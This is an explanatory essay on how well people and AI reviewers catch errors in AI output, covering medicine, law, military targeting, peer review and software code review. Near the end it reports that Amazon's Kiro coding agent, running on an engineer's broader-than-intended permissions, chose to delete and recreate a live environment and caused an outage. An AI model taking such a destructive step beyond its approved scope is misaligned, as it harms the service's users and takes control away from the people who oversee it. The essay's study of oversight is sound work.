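Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, reached very different figures for the harm from wrong AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The most important question was whether an estimate fell above or below 25 per cent, a threshold for reliable DNA testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or 7 per cent, experts switched from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side after seeing incorrect AI advice, while the advice led them to correct a mistake in only 29. On average, estimates were nevertheless closer to the truth with AI, about 12 percentage points away instead of 14.

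In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to their patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the accuracy of the AI systems. The lung model was wrong in 120 observations, whereas the tumour-cell model made substantial errors on about half its images. If the 12 harmful observations all fall among the 120 errors, the pathologists went wrong in one tenth of the cases where the AI could have misled them. A low overall figure can therefore reflect the AI's accuracy more than the reviewers' vigilance.

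Some of the 38 harmful changes in the tumour-cell study may also have been ordinary inconsistency, since people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers. The study is more informative about time pressure, which it tested by showing half the images with a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 of 280 judgements each), but the estimates in those cases were off by 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time.

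Other trials found little harm, or clear benefits from review. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Doctors' notes were practically indistinguishable whether or not they had the chatbot's help. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught a mistake. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses. The cardiologists usually identified the fabrications when overseeing the system, and together they and the system made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 per cent figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may omit fabrications they did not recognise.

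According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, clinicians' editing cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Omissions were harder to spot, because the editor has to notice that something is missing. Someone who was in the room can do this from memory, but a colleague who was not would need a recording.

Review can also introduce mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors with AI outperformed doctors using conventional resources but did not clearly beat the AI by itself. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and treat this as the most demanding standard for oversight. If an organisation assumes synergy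 without measuring it, its reviewers may be replacing right answers with wrong ones.

### When errors are rare

As AI improves, a worker may rationally decide that checking isn't worth the effort. People who are still trying to check can also lose attention. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. After many images with nothing to find, people tend to give up sooner.

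Reviewers still missed fewer targets in total when targets were rarer, 0.3 per cent of all images instead of 3.5 per cent. Reviewers check less reliably when errors are rare, but in this experiment having fewer targets to find outweighed that effect.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and more often accepted the AI's choice automatically, while recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. This result fits the incentive models, in which a better system can lower the quality of the joint work. It does not support choosing bad AI, because the systems of 2022 were much less capable than today's, and a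 sufficiently accurate system would outperform the recruiters even if they contributed nothing.

### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies, though meant to protect people, can legitimise systems that should not be in use. Public bodies want to use algorithms with serious known flaws, such as inaccuracy or bias, and they answer objections by promising that a person will oversee the algorithm and override it when it is wrong. Green examined 41 such policies and, drawing on experiments, argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, because they accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. The requirement therefore leaves the flaws largely in place, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt and gives the public body and the supplier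 someone else to blame.

It is too strong to say that people cannot oversee algorithms. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a US child-welfare hotline using a risk score. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call that the algorithm lacked. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also corrected far more answers than they spoiled. Green, however, needs only the weaker claim that governments assume oversight will work without testing it in the setting where they rely on it.

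If a public body would have used a flawed algorithm anyway, a weak reviewer is better than none. But if a minister or a court allowed the algorithm because review was promised, the fair comparison is with not using it at all. Which comparison applies depends on the politics of each decision, so experiments on reviewers cannot settle it.

Green would require a public body to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The body would then have to submit both claims to public review. Green does not propose simply removing human reviewers, but his proposal would move the burden of proof from them to the institution. The process would be slow, and evidence about one version of an AI system may not apply to the version that replaces it a few months later.

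### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Drafting a consulting report is not among them, so most of the office work that produces invented citations falls outside the article.

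Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

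The two articles explicitly cover information, skill and authority. Time is at most implied by "support", and nothing in the articles requires employers to give reviewers an incentive to check carefully. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI. Green's objection applies insofar as a company can comply by providing a stop button and a training course without measuring how many errors its overseers catch. Gaube and colleagues note that even testing for compliance is difficult, because the legal criteria are hard to turn into measures.

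Under the original timetable, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under the postponed timetable the article is not yet binding, so an organisation needs to check the date for its kind of system in the current, amended text of the Act.

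### A thousand targets in a day

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, where poor oversight can do the most harm. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

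A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel, so they can spend longer than that on each target. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes per target, and 100 teams almost two and a half hours. Planners may also have examined many targets before the war began. The pace alone therefore does not prove that review was superficial, though it leaves little spare time if a difficult case needs several hours.

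Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Each would need a different remedy. If the file on a building is out of date, giving a reviewer more time before approving a strike would not help without a recent image or a report from someone who knows the place. An ignored warning means that somebody had the information but could not get others to act on it. Over-reliance on AI suggests that the people approving targets had access to contrary evidence but did not look for it or gave it too little weight.

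Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could be true even if oversight failed, since software can process an old record as its designers intended. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

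The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot establish what the person who approved the strike saw, how long they had, or whether anyone who doubted the target had the power to stop the attack.

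## Verification: which checks catch which errors

A reviewer with the time, skill and authority to stop an error still needs a check that can reveal it. Most people begin by reading for plausibility, asking whether a document makes sense, fits what they already know and looks complete. Verification, by contrast, requires evidence from outside the document. Reading for plausibility can expose a contradiction, or a book title as odd as the one Chris Rudge noticed in the Deloitte report. But a reviewer can read a document carefully many times and still miss a false statement that fits its surroundings.

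*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) argues that AI output tends to get less scrutiny than it needs because it looks polished, and that teams plan for the seconds it takes to generate a 20-page report but forget the hours it takes to check one. The paper offers no measurements, but *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from 2023 interviews with 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Drafting was rarely the hard part for these workers. The important work was making a draft defensible before a client saw it, which included searching for real sources when the AI's references failed.

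### What each check can reveal

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the source | Invented sources, false quotations, claims the source does not support | Important sources nobody cited, mistakes in the source itself | About a minute to see whether a source exists, often far longer to see whether it supports the claim |
| Recalculating | Arithmetic slips, totals that do not match, wrong units | Wrong input data, an unsuitable formula | Low if the data and method are available |
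| Running tests | Software that fails on a tested case | Failures on cases nobody thought of | Skilled time to write the tests, almost nothing to rerun them |
| A second expert working blind | Poor judgements, omissions, misreadings | Mistakes common to the whole profession | About as much as doing the work again |
| Another AI system | Inconsistencies, numerical slips, many faults in reasoning | Errors the two systems share, many omissions | Often under a dollar to run, plus someone's time to sort real errors from false alarms |
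| Formal proof | Any gap in the logic | A false assumption, or a statement that does not express what people wanted | High, and possible only for claims that people can state mathematically |

An invented citation is the easiest of these errors to expose, because anyone can check a catalogue to see whether a book exists. At a minute each, one person could have looked up all 141 footnotes in the Deloitte report in under two and a half hours.

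Recalculating a figure catches arithmetic errors but not wrong inputs. If an AI-drafted budget multiplies 120 employees by a $900 training fee and gets $108,000, a calculator will confirm the total, but it will not show that the fee went up to $1,100 last month. Formal proof, in which a computer can check every step of a derivation, has a similar limit. It can establish that payroll software never pays less than the legal minimum, but if someone typed in last year's minimum wage, employees are underpaid even though the proof is valid.

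Poor judgements and omissions are much harder to find. Suppose an AI-drafted report recommends closing a clinic because few patients use it, but does not mention that the next clinic is 90 minutes away. Every figure may be correct and every source real. A reviewer has to know what the report should contain to notice what is missing. A checklist written in advance can cover the omissions people foresee. The best chance of catching the others is to have an expert work from the original records without seeing the draft, since they might think of the distance unprompted. Someone who reads the draft first is likely to concentrate on the issues it covers.

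### The arithmetic of combined checks

If two checks each catch 80 per cent of errors, it is tempting to multiply their miss rates:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Only 4 per cent of errors would escape. That is correct if the checks are independent, meaning that their failures are unrelated, so the second catches its usual 80 per cent of whatever the first missed. But the errors that the first check missed are often the hard ones. If the second check misses 70 per cent of those, the result is

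0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

and 14 per cent escape, three and a half times as many. An organisation that tested each check separately would measure 80 per cent both times and expect 4 per cent to escape. To find the true figure, it has to try the second check on errors that have already got past the first.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports how often AI software gave its highest risk score to mammograms (breast X-rays) from women who had cancer. The newest version did so for 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, but for only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The figures for an older version were 87.1 and 45.0 per cent. The upgrade therefore improved the AI on cancers that screening was already finding, but not on interval cancers. Part of the gap between the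 two groups is unavoidable, since some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram.

Showing a second reviewer the result of the first check can make the two checks dependent. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked AI models to look for security flaws in short pieces of software and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the supposed gap and often found none. Having a model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could be due to chance. Reassuring notes may need more checking than warnings, because they give the next reviewer a reason to stop looking.

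### Checking a sample

When there are too many outputs to check them all, an organisation can examine a random sample. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among n random outputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 output in 100 is wrong, a sample of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance of including an error. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes a sample of 299, or 2,995 if only 1 output in 1,000 is wrong. An organisation that checks 299 outputs and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 outputs are wrong.

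These numbers are correct only if the examiner recognises every error. An examiner who catches 80 per cent of errors needs to check 373 outputs instead of 299, and one who reads only for plausibility might check thousands without noticing an invented book.

Sampling also misses most errors. If 10,000 outputs have an error rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 299 will contain about three of the 100 errors, and the other 97 will go out unless finding those three prompts a wider search. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often a system fails, but it does little to protect any particular client.

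### Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

An inexpensive way to add a check is to have one company's AI system review the work of another company's system. This check is less useful if the two systems make the same mistakes, and most of the evidence suggests they often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. An AI judge with no answer key will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would have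 given the same one, and the judges in this study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Stopping a model from marking its own work is not enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that AI judges gave higher scores to other models the more similar those models were to the judge.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Two judges that are each wrong on 8 per cent of pairs would then both be wrong on about 5 per cent, rather than 0.64 per cent. So when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong roughly six times in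 ten.

The researchers convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the effective number is 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely better than the single-judge average of 92 per cent. Weaker models' errors overlapped less with those of other models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three best models.

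Some of the shared errors may be faults in the answer key. If 4 per cent of the reference answers were wrong, good judges would all lose marks on the same pairs, which would explain most of the overlap. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key changed the correlation very little, but they report this for five weaker models, which made many more errors to begin with and were each used with two styles of prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge went wrong in the same places. It lists unstated marking conventions and disagreement between human markers among the possible causes.

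*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The 0.77 figure deserves less weight because it partly measures how hard the events were to predict. For example, two forecasters who answered "60 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

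Different models also seem to make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at checking AI agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. A second model could therefore catch many errors that the first misses. The models' errors may still be related, because two checkers that were each wrong 10 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, would overlap by only about 5 per cent, if overlap means the share of their combined errors that both made.

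Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews by the same model with reviews by different models, using 30 AI-generated programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7 per cent. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. A cheap model from another company was no better than the original. Song excluded one batch of same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain, and has no raw output for the rest.

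### How well AI reviewers find errors

Researchers usually test AI reviewers with seeded errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial product called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

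All seven errors that every AI system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out any inconvenient results, but none of the AI systems did.

GPT-5.5 cost $0.30 a paper, or about four cents for each planted error it caught. Refine.ink, a specialised service that found some errors the others missed, cost about $50 a paper. The time needed to read the comments is a bigger burden than the price. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were right. At two minutes a comment, going through them would take more than an hour and a half per paper. The 11 systems in Litvak's comparison made over 3,600 comments in total, so someone who wanted to find all 93 errors would have many comments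 to sort through.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got similar results across eight research fields. Their best system caught 71.6 per cent of planted errors, and six models combined caught 83.3 per cent. They also opened the system to the public, and it produced 1,360 reviews. Users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

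*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results by type of error, based on 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The team's own system, Skepthical, must open the cited papers and check numbers with code. In the astrophysics papers it caught 47 per cent of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent. These errors misrepresented real papers, for example by reversing a conclusion, and Skepthical missed over half of them even with the source open.

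Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but, according to the logs, never did. When the researchers gave it detailed instructions, it wrote and ran programs to check the numbers and caught 91 per cent of the numerical errors in astrophysics. The same model with the same instructions but no tools caught 79 per cent. When asked in one sentence for a referee's report, Claude Code wrote no programs and caught 42 per cent. A statement that AI has checked a document, like the one Steven Feldman made about his court brief, therefore means little without a record of which sources the system opened and which calculations it ran.

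On the machine-learning papers, opening the sources gave Skepthical no advantage, probably because the models already knew that literature well. Its overall lead is also fragile, since GPT-5.5 alone came within two percentage points of it in both fields when given a shorter set of instructions.

Zubeldia and colleagues also measured false alarms by giving each system clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30 per cent false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Other AI models did most of the marking, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

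Faulty reasoning can be harder to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27 per cent of the errors, and three others caught between 15 and 21 per cent. These systems ran on less capable models than GPT-5.5, so the figures do not show what the leading models would achieve. Some failures were avoidable, because the system had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

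Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones that AI systems make in ordinary work. If omissions are common in ordinary work, detection rates of about 70 per cent are too optimistic. Still, few extra checks cost less than an AI reviewer, and the better ones find many errors that a tired colleague would miss. The results don't justify treating an AI review that finds no errors as proof that a document is right.

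### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best-tested redesign of double-checking comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The second reading takes as much work as the first for a modest gain. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an analysis of earlier studies in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Their trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms for which a second reading was most useful.

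The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, roughly a tenth of the total, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after looking at the unmarked images. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict.

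Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Healio's *Q&A* (2025) gives the counts of cancers found and women recalled for further tests, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts of interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
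|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group than in the group without AI (46,345 compared with 83,231).

The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would not lead to a rate more than 20 per cent higher. The result met that standard, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

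The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Two randomly chosen groups of almost equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, so many of the additional ones would presumably have come to light more than two years later, or never have caused harm. Even so, the radiologists found more cancers with little more than half the readings and only seven more false alarms.

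The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so it cannot show which helped more. It used one AI product and one reading centre, where nearly all the radiologists were experienced. The ScreenTrustCAD study instead prioritised independence by having two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this design worked better than conventional reading, but it still requires two human readings.

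The Swedish method may not work for open-ended writing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. They look for cancer in every image, and biopsies and cancer registries eventually show whether it was there. The developers of the Swedish trial's software could train and test it on more than 200,000 examinations. No consulting firm has a comparable collection of reports with every error identified, and there are many more ways to get a report wrong than to misread a mammogram. The review *Augmentation or erosion* also treats image reading separately from open-ended clinical reasoning.

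Scoring written work for risk has another problem that mammogram screening avoids, because the AI system that scores a report may also have written it. If so, a report with a mistake the system cannot recognise will receive a low score and therefore only one reader. A firm could still give a second reader to the riskiest tenth of its documents, such as those that make new legal claims. It would first have to test whether most of the mistakes in its own past work fall within that tenth, and then keep sampling the other nine tenths to learn what the score misses.

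### Matching checks to the task

Bara proposes giving AI systems different levels of autonomy, with more validation where the risk is higher, but has not yet tested the scheme in real organisations. The principle is sound in simple cases, and how easily people can reverse an error matters as much as the harm it does. If an error is easy to undo, an organisation can release the work and check a sample afterwards. Payments, court filings and doses of medicine need to be checked beforehand. An error is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time, so a wrong formula in a monthly forecast can do lasting damage even though correcting the spreadsheet takes a minute.

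For an internal meeting summary, a quick read by someone who was in the room is usually enough. For a public report, it is worth opening every source and recalculating every figure, because readers may act on an error before they see a correction. Having a second expert redo the whole report would rarely be worthwhile, but the expert could work through the one or two most important conclusions without seeing the report's answers. When an action could seriously injure someone or cannot be undone, a second person should decide from the original records before seeing the AI's recommendation. An AI reviewer can be useful in all these cases, as long as it does not replace a check that would catch a different kind of error.

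Checking some work may take more effort than AI saves. The small businesses that Abdulhamid and colleagues studied did not use AI at all for certain tasks, which makes sense when the only adequate check is to redo the work.

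## Code review when AI writes faster than people can read

Software teams already run several checks on each change. AI multiplies the number of changes, which puts the most strain on code review, the one check that requires a person to read them.

Suppose a developer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. The developer saves the edits as commits (recorded sets of changes) and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the shop's main code. Automated tests might reveal that the new code crashes when a basket is empty. A second developer then reads the change and might notice that it gives free delivery when the total before discounts is over £50, although under the shop's terms the total after discounts must be over £50. The tests would miss this error if the person who wrote them had misread the terms in the same way.

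After the merge, the shop might use a staged release, giving the new version to 1 per cent of its customers and watching for trouble, such as failed payments on older phones, before adding more. If something breaks, the team rolls back to the earlier version. Staged releases and rollbacks limit the harm from faults that people notice quickly, but they do little about a 40p undercharge that nobody spots for a year. A rollback also cannot recall emails that have already been sent.

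### Wait, skim or skip

A team that makes ten changes a day and spends 30 minutes reviewing each needs five hours of reviewer time a day. If AI doubles the number of changes and nobody adds reviewers, the team needs ten hours but still has five. It can let changes wait, but the queue then grows by ten a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. Otherwise, it has to skim every change in 15 minutes or leave half of them unreviewed.

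Suppose one change in ten contains a fault that the tests miss, a full review catches 60 per cent of these faults, and a 15-minute review catches 40 per cent. Before AI, 0.4 faults a day got past the reviewers. With 20 changes a day, giving each a 15-minute review lets through 1.2 faults, and fully reviewing a random half lets through 1.4. If the team can identify a riskier half that contains three quarters of the faults, fully reviewing only that half lets through 1.1. This is slightly better than the 15-minute reviews, but the advantage disappears if the riskier half contains only two thirds of the faults.

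### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies records of 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within 12 months. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, and output roughly reached the target in the tenth month.

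| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

These developers mostly seem to have done more work rather than padded their numbers, as employees under usage mandates have done. They could easily have raised the count by splitting work into smaller pieces, but pull requests of ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent of the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose as individual developers took up the tools, and changed little on the date of the announcement. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using them. The researchers'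 main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent. The rest of the increase reflects a company-wide trend that they could not separate from other causes.

Changes at the company waited longer for review, and some were reviewed less carefully or not at all. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The slowest tenth of changes took longer and longer during 2025, and the threshold for that tenth peaked at about 66 hours from first commit to completion. The threshold fell in 2026 because more changes bypassed careful human review. For changes that still received a written comment, it stayed at about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the rise.

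The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, so they are only a rough sign of skimming. There is clearer evidence that reviews were skipped, as the share of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, about nine times as many went unreviewed. The changes were also longer. If reading time is proportional to length, reading twice as many changes of the new median size takes about three and a half times as long.

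Despite this, reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly as a share of all changes. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the revert rate is an imperfect measure of harm. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and finds undoing it easier than repairing it. The rate therefore excludes undiscovered faults, such as an unnoticed data leak, and it doesn't reflect severity, since a revert after a six-hour outage counts the same as one for a misplaced button.

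Reverts can also fall as a share of all changes while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, but the researchers could not tell whether these repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. In the two weeks after developers merged an AI-written change, fixes rose no more than new features did, though the researchers could not match fixes to the files that change had touched.

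### More code than finished software

Counting pull requests also overstates how much more software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. AI tools raised commits by 180 per cent, the number of projects each developer worked on by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The release figure treats agents that work alone as having no effect, because they could not publish releases themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 per cent rise in releases. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps did not rise.

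The researchers explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines work from the previous stage with human effort, and more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other. With the values that best fit their data, a stage that receives A times as much work as before produces

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much output. Doubling the incoming work raises output by 43 per cent, and even unlimited incoming work raises it by only 59 per cent. The researchers call the model highly stylised. It also does not establish that review is the main obstacle, since people still have to decide what to build and when to release it.

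A study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton measures review more directly. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers with AI wrote 30 per cent more code, but the amount of software they completed did not rise significantly. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and reviewers wrote 35 per cent more comments on each one. These firms seem to have delayed reviews more than they skipped them. The November 2026 version of the study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

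Large technology companies have the same review backlog. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a Meta paper in which changes per developer rose by 51 per cent in a year and lines per change by 106 per cent, so each developer produced roughly three times as much code. The share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours fell, and reviewers in some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

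### Amazon's outages

Reporters linked AI tools to outages at Amazon in December 2025 and March 2026, though Amazon disputes much of what they wrote. In mid-December, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour outage of a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes a senior AWS employee who called two recent outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the AI agent act without intervention.

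Amazon replied in February that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. It said that the failure affected one service in one of 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Yet in March, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something failed only inside the company.

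Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports that Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than Amazon intended. The deletion therefore went ahead without approval from several people, which a major change normally needs. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards. Amazon confirms that it added such a requirement for access to live systems.

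Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but the permissions don't explain why Kiro used them to delete the system. A company may give an experienced engineer broad access because it trusts that engineer's judgement, but it doesn't have the same grounds to trust an agent that inherits the access.

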